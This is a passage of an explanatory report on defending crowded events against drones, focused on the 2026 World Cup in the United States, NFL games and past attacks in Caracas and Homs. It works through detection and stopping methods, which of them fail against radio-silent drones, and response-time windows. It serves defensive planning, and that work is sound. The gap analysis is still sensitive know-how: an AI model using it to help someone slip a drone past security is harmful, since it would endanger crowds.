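# Protecting crowded public events from drones that can fly without a pilot's signal

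## How drones are steered and how they are stopped

Counter-drone defence means finding small unmanned aircraft in airspace legally closed to them and stopping them before they cause harm. Open-air crowds are difficult to defend because a drone that falls over a stadium lands on people, and because the crowd's phones create heavy radio traffic. The football World Cup of June and July 2026 brought 78 matches to 11 American host cities, where officers seized more than 700 drones, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Most of the people flying them wanted pictures. According to *Playbook or Rental?* (2026), an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, careless hobbyists are the most likely threat to such an event, and the defence is meant for the rare deliberate attacker.

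Much counter-drone equipment detects the radio signal between drone and pilot, then blocks or imitates it. Some drones now fly without that signal. *Safeguarding the World Cup* (2026), a review of the tournament's defences by the market-research firm Forecast International, notes that jamming and takeover then have nothing to act on. Which tools still work depends on what the drone relies on to fly.

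### What a drone depends on

A drone needs commands and an estimate of its position to reach a destination. It can get them from a control link, satellite navigation, and its own sensors and computer.

A pilot steers a drone and receives its video over a radio connection called the control link. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, makes the Mini 5 Pro, a camera drone of about 250 grams. Its control link uses bands around 2.4 and 5 gigahertz, as home Wi-Fi does. DJI lists a range of up to 20 km over open ground, but only 1.5 to 4 km in a city full of competing signals.

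Satellite navigation means finding a position using GPS and similar systems. The Mini 5 Pro uses GPS, Europe's Galileo and China's BeiDou to hover within half a metre of a chosen point. Onboard autonomy is a drone's ability to navigate, avoid obstacles or follow a target with its own sensors and computer. For this, the Mini 5 Pro uses cameras facing every direction and a laser rangefinder at the front. It holds its position more precisely by camera than by satellite, to within 0.3 m horizontally and 0.1 m vertically.

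Drones range from those a person steers by hand to those that steer themselves, with many mixtures in between. In ordinary consumer flying, the pilot chooses the direction while the computer holds the height, corrects for wind and brakes in front of walls. A pre-programmed drone follows a list of satellite coordinates loaded before take-off. A self-steering drone can navigate by its cameras, without coordinates. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American air-safety regulator, made a related distinction in its notes for airports, *Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019). A semi-autonomous drone, in its terms, flies a programmed route but can still transmit, while a fully autonomous one has no radio and takes no commands in flight.

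For the defender, whether a drone transmits matters more than who steers it. A radio-silent drone sends no radio signal that a detector could pick up, but it is not necessarily autonomous. A fibre-optic drone, for example, has a human pilot for the whole flight. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2026), a white paper from the Center for Internet Security, an American nonprofit, explains that the pilot's commands and the drone's video travel through a thin cable that unwinds behind the aircraft, so there is no radio link to detect or jam. Conversely, a drone that steers itself by camera to follow its owner down a ski slope may stream video to a phone the whole way, and a detector can pick up that signal.

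### What inexpensive drones already do on their own

Inexpensive consumer drones can now fly without continuous commands. The DJI Neo 2, launched in November 2025 at €239, weighs 151 grams and senses obstacles on all sides. Without a remote controller, it can follow a runner or cyclist at up to 12 metres per second (43 km/h) in open areas and return to land on the user's palm (DJI, 2025).

In April 2026 DJI (2026) added the Lito series for beginners. The simpler model, the Lito 1, sells for roughly $400, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). It too senses obstacles all round and tracks a subject that the user selects. DJI states that in good light and over textured ground it also stores its route, so that it can return without a satellite signal. DJI's $249 Mini 4K has no obstacle avoidance. Americans cannot buy the Lito drones because a decision by the Federal Communications Commission,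 the US radio regulator, left these drones without a path to authorisation from 22 December 2025.

A drone that loses its control link can keep flying. On one earlier DJI model, the drone flies itself back along its route to the take-off point once the controller's signal has been missing for more than three seconds, according to a manual quoted by DJI Wanda, an administrator on the company's user forum. Owners can have the drone land or hover instead, according to another older DJI manual. DJI says the newer Mini 5 Pro also avoids buildings on its way back, although its route memory needs visible texture below and more light than obstacle avoidance does.

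When a security team jams the link, such a drone therefore lands where it is, hovers, or flies away on its own, depending on what its owner selected. Its automatic functions do not let a €239 camera drone pick out a distant stadium and fly there. The user selects the subject, and the functions are for filming and safe return. Armies in Ukraine have taken onboard autonomy much further, but even with consumer drones, a defender cannot count on a lost signal to stop the flight.

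### From detection to decision

*Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025), a briefing by engineers at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for police and fire services choosing equipment, divides the defender's work into four steps: detect, track or locate, classify or identify, and mitigate. Strictly, a detection is only a sensor's report that something is there, but in everyday use the word covers the first three steps. Mitigation is the legal term for stopping a drone by jamming, takeover, capture or destruction.

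Once a drone has been identified, a person has to decide whether to act. Detection systems cannot determine what a pilot intends or how dangerous the drone is, according to the FAA notes. In *One day protecting the World Cup*, Murray (2026) followed a Coast Guard team through this routine at Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara, California. When the first drone of the afternoon appeared on the screens, an operator found its serial number on the FAA's list of approved flights, and the people in the room relaxed.

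At an earlier match, Algeria against Jordan, a drone flew fast and straight toward the stadium. The mission commander confirmed the track, checked the list, judged the threat, coordinated with officers on the ground and chose a response. Meanwhile, a police car drove toward the drone and a colleague stood by with an interceptor. Within four minutes officers had found both the drone and its pilot, who had wanted a video of the match.

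### Finding the drone

A radio detector picks up a drone's control link or video signal and compares it with a library of known drone signals. A match can give the make and model. Some systems also locate the controller, so police can approach the person holding it. According to the Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations*, a guide on privacy, detection tools analyse the technical form of a transmission and not its content. Remote ID makes detection easier by broadcasting the drone's identity and position, and usually the pilot's position. US rules require it of many drones, but it helps only where the pilot complies.

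A radio detector has to separate the drone's signal from all other radio signals, which is harder in a full stadium. The DHS engineers found that background radio activity typically rises by 10 decibels, a factor of ten in power, for a receiver inside a stadium during a mass gathering. Over open ground, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so the drone has to be closer by a factor of √10, about 3.2, to stand out as clearly as it did before the crowd came. This is why the engineers estimate that the sensor's range shrinks to about 30 per cent.

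Better placement recovers some of the loss. The engineers recommend sites away from the crowd and phone masts, with a clear line of sight, usually on roofs. During the event, Coast Guard operators also go out to the sensors and reposition antennas when phones and broadcasters crowd the spectrum, according to Lieutenant James Hockler, who manages the service's counter-drone programme (Seck, 2026, *Coast Guard is providing key counter-drone defense for World Cup*).

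Radar sends out radio waves and detects their reflections, so defenders use it when a drone may not be transmitting a signal. Small drones reflect weakly and can be confused with birds, which radar also picks up. To tell them apart, software sorts the tracks by speed, strength of reflection and the small frequency shifts that moving parts such as propellers add to the echo. The FAA notes list hovering drones as a known difficulty, and each radar site in the United States needs its own licence.

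Ordinary and infrared cameras show an operator what the object is. They can watch only a small part of the sky at useful magnification, so another sensor usually has to point them, and many systems now do this automatically. Microphones pick up the noise of motors and propellers. Like cameras, they need no radio signal from the drone, but they work at shorter ranges. Background noise also degrades them, as even DroneShield, which sells detection equipment, acknowledges on its page *The New Airspace Risk*. This makes them especially unsuited to cheering crowds.

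The FAA classes radar and radio receivers as primary sensors, which raise the alarm, and cameras and microphones as secondary sensors, which confirm it. DHS engineers call a drone "dark" if it flies autonomously or transmits a signal that is not in the receiver's signal library. Radar, cameras and microphones must then detect and confirm the drone without help from radio receivers. The Center for Internet Security says that false alarms are common in dense cities and that no single technology is sufficient.

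### Stopping the drone

The usual way to stop a drone is to find its pilot and have the pilot land it. State and local responders use this method most, according to the DHS engineers. Federal practice is similar. The FBI detected more than 1,400 illegal drones at major events in recent years and used technical mitigation against only about 175, according to Autonomy Global's *FIFA’s World Cup Will Be America’s Biggest Counter‑UAS Stress Test*. At the Super Bowl, the FBI flew its own drones as lookouts, and agents saw suspected operators within about 60 seconds. Finding the pilot works best when the controller transmits, because officers can use the signal to locate the pilot.

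Jamming drowns out the control link or the satellite navigation signal with radio noise. Broadband jamming covers whole frequency bands at high power. Targeted jamming copies the drone link's channel-hopping pattern, millisecond by millisecond, and disturbs less of the surrounding radio traffic. Both carry risks near a crowd. CSIS points out that a jammed drone still has to come down somewhere. The DHS engineers warn that broadband jamming can also cut public communications, and that some emergency services still rely on the same bands.

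In spoofing, the defender transmits counterfeit satellite navigation signals, and the drone's receiver computes a false position from them. Other receivers within range may do the same, including those in passing aircraft. This is a serious concern at stadiums near airports, such as Levi's Stadium.

Protocol takeover equipment imitates the pilot's signal to shut out the real controller and command the drone to land. Hockler told Seck that the Coast Guard can use it to force a drone down at a chosen spot or send it back to its pilot. Over a crowd, this is the gentlest electronic method because the drone descends under control and the stadium's other radio traffic continues. It also requires the most of the drone, which must have a control link that uses a protocol the equipment can handle.

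Physical interception means stopping a drone with a net, another drone, a projectile, a laser or microwaves. Net guns reach up to about 300 m, according to manufacturers' figures collected by DHS. Interceptor drones reach further and either ram the intruder or catch it in a net. Lasers burn the airframe, and microwave weapons overload the electronics. These tools don't depend on any signal, but they must get close or be aimed precisely, and a hit over packed stands can drop debris on people. For this reason, the only kinetic interceptor among the publicly known systems for the World Cup catches its target in a tethered net and tows it away intact, according to CSIS.

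Geofencing is software in the drone that blocks or warns against flight in listed areas. It needs no sensor, operator or decision at the stadium, but it works only if the maker has installed it, the list is up to date and the drone can determine its position. A temporary flight restriction, by contrast, is a US order that closes the airspace around an event for a set time. The pilot must obey it, but it does not itself prevent the drone from flying.

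The comparison below shows which tools could work against each of four kinds of drone. "Yes" means that the tool has something to act on, not that it will succeed.

| Tool | What it needs from the drone | Piloted by radio | Pre-programmed, with satellite navigation | Fibre-optic | Self-steering by camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio detector | A radio signal from drone or controller | Yes | Only if it still transmits | No | Only if it still transmits |
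| Radar | A reflecting body, preferably in motion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Camera | A clear view, and a cue from another sensor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microphone | Audible motors at short range | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding the pilot | A person nearby, and a way to trace them | Yes, by the signal | Hard: the person who launched it may send no signal | Pilot exists but sends no signal | Hard, for the same reason as a pre-programmed drone |
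| Jamming the control link | A link in use | Yes; the drone then lands, hovers or returns | No | No | No |
| Jamming or spoofing satellite navigation | Reliance on satellite position | Partly; the pilot can still steer by video | Yes | Little effect; the pilot steers by video | Little effect |
| Protocol takeover | A link with a protocol the equipment can imitate | Yes | Only if it keeps a link open | No | Only if it keeps a link open |
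| Physical interception | A body within reach | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geofencing | The maker's software and a known position | If installed | If installed | If installed | If installed |

Nearly all the methods in the table can be used against a radio-piloted drone, the type the World Cup defences suited best. Against a fibre-optic drone, the remaining options are radar, cameras, microphones, physical interception and what police on the ground can see. The same options remain against a self-steering drone that sends no signals, but there may be nobody holding a controller when the police arrive.

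### How much time there is

Each step in the chain takes time, and the time available is the drone's distance when the defenders first detect it, divided by its speed. The closed airspace around each World Cup stadium extended 3.5 miles (5.6 km) and rose to 3,000 feet. The speeds below range from 12 m/s, the pace at which a beginner's drone follows a subject, to 30 m/s, well above what DJI lists for its small camera drones. The 18 m/s figure is the top speed DJI lists for the Lito 1.

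| Speed | From the edge of the closed airspace (5.6 km) | From a first detection at 1.5 km |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s (43 km/h) | about 470 seconds | 125 seconds |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | about 375 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 18 m/s (65 km/h) | about 310 seconds | 83 seconds |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | about 190 seconds | 50 seconds |

The left-hand column is generous because it assumes that somebody detects the drone as it crosses the line, which exists only in law. The time available to respond starts when a sensor reports something, and buildings, terrain and radio noise all delay that report until the drone is closer to the stadium. If the crowd's phones cut a radio receiver's range to 30 per cent, a range of 5 km in quiet conditions falls to 1.5 km, the distance used in the right-hand column.

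According to CSIS, officials who ran the tournament's air defence said they had roughly 90 seconds to decide after detecting a drone. They did not specify a distance or speed, but a drone covers 1.35 km in that time at 15 m/s and 2.7 km at 30 m/s. A drone first detected 1.5 km away would therefore arrive ten seconds after the 90 seconds are up at the slower speed, and 40 seconds before at the faster speed.

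Officers in Santa Clara took four minutes to reach the pilot, and a drone at 15 m/s flies 3.6 km in that time. A ground search can therefore be enough on its own only if the drone is detected early or approaches slowly. The 60 seconds the FBI took to spot a pilot at the Super Bowl would fit within the 100 seconds of the slower case but not the 50 of the faster one, and the drone would still have to be landed. Physical tools also have little time to work, since a drone crosses the full 300 m reach of a net gun in 20 seconds at 15 m/s and in 10 seconds at 30 m/s.

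Petty Officer Brock Whorton, the watch commander in Santa Clara, told Murray that at first every drone made him feel he had to rush, but with experience he realised "you have time to make decisions". That is plausible for the drones he mostly handled, which radio receivers detect from a long way out and which have a serial number to check and a pilot to visit. A radio-silent drone transmits no serial number and no signal that leads to the pilot, so the time to decide starts only when radar, a microphone or a camera detects the aircraft itself.

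## The 2026 World Cup and ordinary match days in the United States

According to CSIS, the World Cup provided the first working record of how an American counter-drone defence operates on a national scale. The tournament covered 11 metropolitan areas over 39 days, sometimes with simultaneous matches, whereas a Super Bowl takes place in one city on one day.

### Closed airspace and chain of command

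The FAA issued nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's press release *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026). The largest were around stadiums, with a radius of 3.5 miles and a ceiling of 3,000 feet. Around the fan festivals, where people watched matches on big screens, the radius was one mile and the ceiling 1,000 feet. Team hotels, base camps and training grounds also had restrictions. Each stadium zone covered about 38 square miles (100 km²), twelve times the area of a fan festival zone. In a large city, that area includes many homes, whose residents could not legally fly a drone from their own gardens while the restriction was in force.

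The FBI directed the drone defence in Los Angeles, Miami and New York, and branches of DHS directed it in the other eight areas. State and local officers worked under FBI supervision. About 60 of them had taken a two-week FBI course and served as temporary federal officers, because the rules for using their own powers to stop drones were not yet in place. Northern Command, the military headquarters for North America, was responsible for coordinating the agencies. At a planning exercise in January, one of its directors, Rear Admiral Gregory Newkirk, said he wanted to avoid a crisis in which agencies were "looking around the room" for the person who decides.

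### Equipment bought in a hurry

DHS opened its office for buying counter-drone equipment in January 2026, five months before the first match. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of DHS, awarded $250 million to the host states 25 days after applications closed. Then a dispute in Congress over immigration enforcement shut down most of the department for 76 days. The states had grants that nobody could administer, according to Route Fifty's *How the World Cup became a ‘forcing function’ for drone security*, and some cities were still installing equipment and training staff in the last weeks before kick-off. Rich Fahle of Airspace Link, which sells software for managing drone flights, called the rollout "somewhat chaotic". Trey Lee, a Coast Guard technician, told Murray that much of his team's equipment arrived at the last minute and gave them a lot of trouble at first.

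The host cities detected drones with radar, radio receivers and cameras much like those that armies use. They were more cautious in choosing equipment to stop drones, because of the crowds and the busy radio spectrum. Sentrycs and D-Fend Solutions supplied protocol takeover equipment. D-Fend says several cities used its system "extensively", but does not say how many drones the system landed. DHS warned in May that uncoordinated systems could interfere with each other and leave gaps in coverage, and CSIS gives the example of one agency's jammer disrupting another's emergency radio network.

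Detection raised a similar problem, because the two states and several counties and cities involved in Kansas City's defence each had their own system. Airspace Link had to combine these into one picture that every agency could see.

In May, DHS bought a net-carrying interceptor for each stadium as a last resort, at $1 million apiece. Police used their own drones more from day to day. Dallas had nine, eight of them docked at fire stations and one at the fan festival, according to FedScoop's *Drones in Dallas* (2026). When a police drone spotted an unauthorised one, its camera could help the FBI find the pilot. The police drones have onboard autonomy that lets them avoid obstacles, plan a route to a destination, and keep following a person the police pilot has clicked on.

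### A match day in Santa Clara

The Coast Guard, which covered the matches in Santa Clara and near Boston, had more than 70 counter-drone operators on the two coasts that summer. Many were new to the work and had trained for 13 weeks after earlier jobs in law enforcement, electronics or storekeeping. Murray's account of the 1 July match between the United States and Bosnia-Herzegovina describes how the operators spent the day.

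In the morning, one sensor would not connect to the network. The team checked its power and connection, then found that someone had set it up for a different mission. Correcting the setup closed the gap in coverage.

The flight restriction began at 2 p.m., three hours before kick-off. From then on, an operator in an unmarked vehicle in the stadium car park tracked every aircraft and drone in the area on a laptop. In a county building a few miles away, other Coast Guard operators monitored radar, radio and camera feeds alongside the FBI, the FAA and local police. Chief Petty Officer Jason Garrett stood beside the stadium with the interceptor, its batteries charged. A bomb squad was nearby in case he had to bring back a captured drone. Garrett told Murray that he constantly rehearsed the launch in his head, going over every building and grove of trees, because the interceptor would also be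 flying over people and could crash.

Midway through the match, the crew in the car park drove to the top level of a parking garage to give their sensors a better view. The day stayed quiet. Murray attributes this to the nearby San Jose International Airport, which meant local pilots already knew about flight restrictions. The restriction stayed in force after the final whistle while thousands of people walked to their cars and trains, and the team took down its antennas only when the crowd had gone.

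The match between Algeria and Jordan, earlier in the tournament, had been more tense. As a drone headed for the stadium, police drove toward it while a Coast Guard crew tried to get its own vehicle between the drone and the stadium. Murray writes that the mission commander kept the drone away from the stadium but does not explain how. When officers found the pilot, the FBI took the drone, one of 700 seized during the tournament.

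### What the seizure count measures

By the end of the tournament, the FBI had detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the closed zones, and federal officers had seized more than 700, fewer than half of them (Putman, 2026, *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*).

A seizure means that officers took the drone from the person flying it, not that they forced it out of the sky. In Los Angeles, where agents seized 59, most operators landed when the FBI told them to, according to KFI AM 640's *FBI: 59 Drones Seized in LA During World Cup* (2026). Officials have not always made this distinction. In the Transportation Department's press release, the transportation secretary speaks of seizing more than 700 drones, while the FBI director, Kash Patel, says "we took down over 700 drones". Route Fifty wrote that authorities had "downed" them.

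The press release gives no separate figure for jamming, takeover or nets. At earlier major events, the FBI used technical means against about 175 of the more than 1,400 illegal drones it detected, or about one in eight. As a rough guide, the same proportion of 1,600 would be about 200. The actual number for the World Cup could well be higher, because far more teams had the equipment.

Accounts from host cities suggest some reasons why more than half of the detected drones stayed with their owners. Officers have to reach the pilot while the pilot is still there, and someone who lands after a minute and walks off is hard to trace. Judging how much of a threat each drone poses also "requires a significant number of law enforcement resources", Joe Rothrock, who heads the FBI's Dallas office, told FedScoop. Some pilots probably turned back at the edge of the zone. Some drones may also have been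 counted more than once, because several agencies ran their own sensors in the same city.

Local counts differed widely and cover different periods. Officers in the Dallas area seized more than 90 drones up to the semi-final there, mostly on match days, and the New York police had seized 97 by early July, according to *NYPD Seizes Nearly 100 Drones During World Cup Security Push* (2026). The FBI seized five at the Egypt–Belgium match in Seattle, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *FBI seizes illegal drones near Seattle Stadium during FIFA World Cup match*.

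The law allowed fines of up to $100,000, but the known penalties vary widely. One pilot in Los Angeles received a $130 citation. Prosecutors charged four people over flights around events in Houston. In Dallas, the FBI filed a criminal complaint against at least one person, who could face three years in prison. In Atlanta, agents arrested a man they said they had seen flying a drone near the fan festival on 12 June, according to the Justice Department (2026). In total, at least six people in three cities faced criminal cases, compared with more than 700 seizures. FBI staff in Dallas said pilots there were often unaware of the restrictions.

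None of the seized drones was reported to carry a weapon. In the first week, an Iran-linked hacking group claimed to have broken into the FBI's counter-drone video feeds, but the security company that publicized the claim found that the group's evidence was marketing footage from 2024. In a case that did not involve a World Cup match, prosecutors announced charges that month over an alleged plot to attack an event at the White House with drones carrying explosives.

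CSIS concluded during the tournament that the command system had so far faced only hobbyists. People who want pictures of a match generally use consumer drones that transmit, so the 700 seizures are limited evidence about drones that need no pilot's signal. Neither Murray's account nor the official totals mention a radio-silent drone, so the tournament provides no evidence of how quickly the teams would have found one or what they could have done about it.

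### A garden a mile from the fan festival

The strict defence also penalised people who posed no danger. On 14 June a youth gardening group in South Los Angeles was celebrating a garden it built on a former oil-drilling site. Someone flew a camera drone about 50 feet (15 m) up to help a student adjust a border. The garden is roughly a mile from the Memorial Coliseum, which was hosting a fan festival, and the flight was inside the one-mile zone. Two police cars arrived within minutes, according to The LA Local (2026), a neighbourhood news site, and Homeland Security and FBI agents followed. The FBI took the drone, and the pilot received the $130 citation.

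Tyler (2026), in *L.A. Doesn’t Have Enough Police for the Olympics*, counts eight officers and says that nobody had told the organisers about the restriction and that the authorities had still not returned the drone by 10 July. Tyler works for SAJE, a Los Angeles community group that campaigns against the 2028 Olympics, so he is not a neutral source, but both accounts agree on the basic facts. The Los Angeles Neighborhood Land Trust, which organised the day, said it was unreasonable to expect residents to know their distance from an event to a tenth of a mile.

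However, pilots are responsible for checking for restrictions, and the FAA runs a free service, B4UFLY, that shows the current ones. Bz Zhang, a project manager at the Land Trust, accepted that the organisers could have been more careful. Paul Goldenberg, who chairs the public safety board of the drone company Draganfly, told The LA Local that the response was appropriate during a global event, though the same flight would probably not have been a problem at another time or place.

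The equipment worked well in this episode. Officers found a small drone flying at about the height of a five-storey building, roughly a mile from the place they were protecting, and reached its pilot in minutes. They could not tell from a distance that the flight was harmless, and federal policy did not require them to. Officials treated each unauthorised drone as a potential threat, and Patel said agents could not risk guessing a pilot's purpose: "If you're in the space, we're going to take you down."

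Police can send eight officers to a garden party when the whole operation has a few dozen drones to seize in the city. The policy is harder to sustain where illegal flights are more common and police are fewer, as they are for most of the year.

### Football Sundays

The National Football League (NFL) counted about a dozen drone incursions in its 2017 season and 2,845 in 2023, according to CSIS. The figure for 2025 was about 2,800. Much of the increase may reflect better detection. Since 2021, every NFL stadium has had to use equipment that detects, tracks and locates drones on game days. Without sensors, staff can count only the drones that somebody sees. The count has been level since 2023, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

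The NFL regular season has 272 games, so 2,800 incursions come to about ten a game. The World Cup's 1,600 detections come to about 20 a match, but they include fan festivals, hotels, training grounds and days without a match. Drone activity on an ordinary NFL Sunday is therefore not much lower than it was at the World Cup, and the NFL season lasts for months every year.

Cathy Lanier, the league's head of security, described the routine at a May 2026 meeting of police chiefs held by the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a Washington think tank for police leaders. When the sensors pick up a drone, a stadium camera automatically turns toward it, and staff can judge its size and whether it is carrying anything. She credited the results to the state and local officers who then go out to find the pilot, according to PERF's *American police leaders discuss the threat of malicious drones*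 (2026).

If the officers do not find the pilot in time, the usual response is to stop the game. Drones delayed three Baltimore Ravens games in two years, according to Capital News Service's *Ravens drone incidents underscore congressional concerns over security safety threats* (2025). Two were playoff games, in January 2024 and January 2025. Magill (2025) reported for the trade site DRONELIFE that a court sentenced the pilot in the 2025 case to a year of supervised probation and 100 hours of community service. Stopping play makes the players safer but does not protect the spectators, who are still in their seats under the drone.

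The same stadium in Baltimore had a different kind of protection on 13 December 2025, when President Trump attended the annual football game between the Army and Navy academies. The closed zone had a radius of two nautical miles (3.7 km) and a ceiling of 2,000 feet from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. The Secret Service, the FAA, the Federal Air Marshals, two military investigation services and two police forces watched the airspace, according to the Washington news station WTOP. During the game the Secret Service used electronic jamming to bring down a drone. The jamming became widely known ten months later, when the *Baltimore Sun* published *Secret Service Jammed Drone During Army-Navy Game in Baltimore* (Chingarande, 2026).

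The jamming is a rare public example of a technical defence working at a full American stadium. Its success indicates that the drone relied on a radio signal, either its control link or satellite navigation. The presence of the agencies was also unusual. At the Ravens' own games earlier that season, stadium and local officers could detect a drone but had no legal power to bring it down.

Detection software can also miss a drone. Sean Patterson, the police chief of the University of Tennessee, said at PERF's meeting that a drone hovered undetected over the 40-yard line of Neyland Stadium in Tennessee during a sold-out concert by the country singer Luke Combs in 2026. The stadium is more than a hundred years old, and Patterson said of an emergency there, "I'm not getting those 80,000 people out." On football game days, it holds 101,915 people, with another 20,000 to 30,000 outside the gates.

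This does not prove that a radio-silent drone flew over the crowd, because a receiver can also miss an ordinary drone when its signal is not in the library or when thousands of phones drown it out. Either way, the drone was above the crowd before the system raised an alarm, and the ground search that works so well on NFL Sundays starts with that alarm.

### The police chiefs' warning about AI

In September 2026, PERF published *A Clear and Present Danger*, a report based on this meeting and on a questionnaire that 269 law enforcement agencies had answered some months earlier. Roughly 150 police executives, federal officials and industry representatives took part in the meeting. Motorola Solutions, which sells technology to police forces, supports the series the report appeared in. SmarterArticles' *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026), a blog essay, points out that the report is more careful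 than its title.

The report mainly argues that the United States should prepare before an attack happens. In the foreword, PERF's director, Chuck Wexler, compares the situation with the "failure of imagination" before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and treats the 700 World Cup seizures as a sign of how common illegal flying has become, even in closely guarded airspace. The report concedes that the country has not yet had even the small drone attacks that have injured people elsewhere, and it found no reports that any of the seized World Cup drones had been turned into weapons. It also says that nobody had been charged with a crime over the use of these drones, which does not fit the cases in Houston, Dallas and Atlanta.

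The New York Times focused its 19 September story about the report on artificial intelligence, but the report itself has surprisingly little about it, according to SmarterArticles. After his visits to Ukraine, Wexler observes that artificial intelligence now guides some drones, "allowing them to operate with little or no active signal to intercept", and that pilots steer others through fibre-optic cables. The newspaper added Ukrainian officials' statement that an AI-guided Russian drone had killed three people.

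These observations are reasonable and the technical concern behind them is sound, but they come from the war in Ukraine. SmarterArticles mentions no American incident in the report that involved a drone steering itself, and the survey's respondents answered before the World Cup. The report is therefore much stronger evidence that illegal drone flights are common in the United States than that AI-guided ones are a present danger there.

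Micheal Torphy, an assistant section chief at the FBI, said that Remote ID, the identity broadcast that most registered drones must send, will only catch the "careless and clueless", but that these make up about 99.5 per cent of the people the FBI encounters. That figure underrepresents pilots whose drones send no signal, because agents mostly encounter people whose drones they can trace, and a silent drone is much harder to trace than one that transmits.

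### Twenty-three thousand flights a month

Deputy Chief Jason Huerta of the New York police gave the largest figure in the debate when he told a PERF meeting that the city had about 23,000 illicit drone flights a month in June and July 2025, or about 750 a day.

SmarterArticles attributes the high number to New York's rules. The city has long banned most drone take-offs and landings, though since 2023 pilots have been able to apply to the police for a permit. Almost anyone who launches a camera drone from a roof or a park without one breaks the law, whatever the purpose. The figure mainly shows how often people fly cheap camera drones despite a near-total ban. If the summer of 2026 was like the one before, New York had some 16,000 illicit flights in three weeks, and the 97 drones that police had seized by early July came to less than one per cent of that. Police had concentrated on the World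 Cup events.

New York police believe one hostile flight would be hard to notice among the many harmless ones. Police Commissioner Jessica Tisch has said drones keep her up at night, and the department is spending $6.5 million on equipment to stop them, according to ABC7 New York's *NYPD taking measures to protect NYC from weaponized drones during World Cup*.

If hostile flights are rare, even a very good system for identifying them would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system wrongly flagged one harmless flight in every 100. Existing detection equipment cannot determine a pilot's intent at all, so this would be a large improvement. Over 23,000 flights a month, the system would flag 230 harmless ones, or seven to eight a day. If one flight that month were hostile and the system were certain to catch it, police would have 231 alarms, and the chance that any given alarm was real would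 be 1 in 231, or about 0.4 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real, the system could wrongly flag only one flight in 23,000.

The same alarm would raise fewer false alerts in places with fewer flights. The table applies it to the three sets of figures, assuming in each case that exactly one flight is hostile and that the alarm catches it.

| Setting | Illegal flights counted | Harmless flights flagged | Chance that an alarm is real |
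|---|---|---|---|
| World Cup, 39 days | 1,600 | 16 | 1 in 17 (6%) |
| NFL, one season | 2,800 | 28 | 1 in 29 (3%) |
| New York City, one month | 23,000 | 230 | 1 in 231 (0.4%) |

The three counts are not strictly comparable. The FBI counted drones that approached closed zones, the NFL counts drones in restricted airspace around its stadiums, and New York counts violations of a city ordinance. PERF advises police forces to record drone incidents in a standard way.

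The differences are still large enough to show how a flight restriction helps defenders. It keeps most law-abiding pilots out, which leaves fewer harmless flights to confuse with a hostile one. At the World Cup there were few enough flights that officers could try to visit every pilot, so they didn't need an alarm that recognises intent. The New York police cannot do this across the whole city, where there are 750 illegal flights a day. Legal flights add to the problem. Americans had registered more than a million drones with the FAA by December 2024, and most flights are legal, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). On 9 November 2026 the Transportation Department announced a joint process for federal agencies to evaluate and deploy counter-drone technology, partly to help them tell legal flights from illegal ones.

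Remote ID can help police set harmless flights aside. If 99.5 per cent of New York's illicit flights broadcast an identity that police could check quickly, 115 a month would remain, about four a day, which is few enough to investigate. The real share of pilots who comply is probably lower, since Torphy's 99.5 per cent refers to people who are careless, not to people whose drones broadcast properly. A radio-silent drone would be among the remaining flights only if radar, a camera or a person on the ground had noticed it.

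## Attacks and plots against gatherings: Caracas 2018, Homs 2023, Washington 2026

Nobody reported a weapon on any of the 700 drones that officers seized at the World Cup, so evidence of what an armed drone does to a crowd, and of what stops it, has to come from the few cases elsewhere. In Caracas in 2018, drones exploded near a military parade. In Homs, Syria, a drone attack in 2023 killed dozens of people at a graduation ceremony. In June 2026 the FBI made arrests in several states over an alleged plan to use drones against a cage-fighting show at the White House, and the show went ahead safely.

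### Caracas, 4 August 2018

Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, was speaking at an open-air parade for the National Guard's anniversary when a blast went off in the air nearby. He and the officials beside him looked up, and bodyguards held protective panels in front of him. Live state television showed rows of soldiers breaking ranks and running down the avenue before the broadcast cut out. Maduro was unhurt. The government said seven soldiers were injured.

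Interior minister Néstor Reverol said two drones carrying explosives had approached the event. He said signal-blocking equipment disoriented one, which exploded away from its target, while the other went out of control and hit an apartment building about two blocks away. Firefighters at the scene told reporters that a gas tank had exploded in one of the flats. A little-known group calling itself Soldiers in T-shirts claimed responsibility online and said snipers had brought the drones down.

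Outside investigators mostly agreed with the government that there had been drones. Bellingcat, a group that analyses publicly available footage, compared the state broadcast with bystanders' videos and concluded within days that there had probably been a drone attack. In 2019 Nick Paton Walsh and colleagues at CNN interviewed a man who said he had helped organise it. Paterson and Khalil (2026) call the incident a failed assassination attempt linked to defectors from the Venezuelan military in *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

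The jamming is harder to verify. Venezuelan officials said they had caught some of the pilots, which suggests that people were steering the drones by radio, and jamming works best against such drones. Reverol's claim is plausible, but no independent investigator has confirmed it. A jammed drone, a drone whose pilot made a mistake and one whose explosive went off too early would look much the same on a phone video. Even if he was right, the jamming did not remove the danger, because one drone still exploded and the other hit a residential building.

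In August 2022 a Venezuelan court convicted 17 people over the attack, including the opposition legislator Juan Requesens, whose supporters said the authorities had forced his confession. The verdicts did not settle whether jamming, gunfire or a malfunction had stopped the drones.

The best-known image of the day was of soldiers running from the parade. They were under orders to stand in line, but a blast overhead scattered them. Concert spectators have no such orders, and they often have fewer ways out than people on a wide avenue.

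### Homs, 5 October 2023

Drones carrying explosives struck the military academy in Homs, a city the Syrian government then held, just after its graduation ceremony ended. Families had come to watch the cadets, and many people were still in the courtyard. The defence minister had attended and left minutes before the attack.

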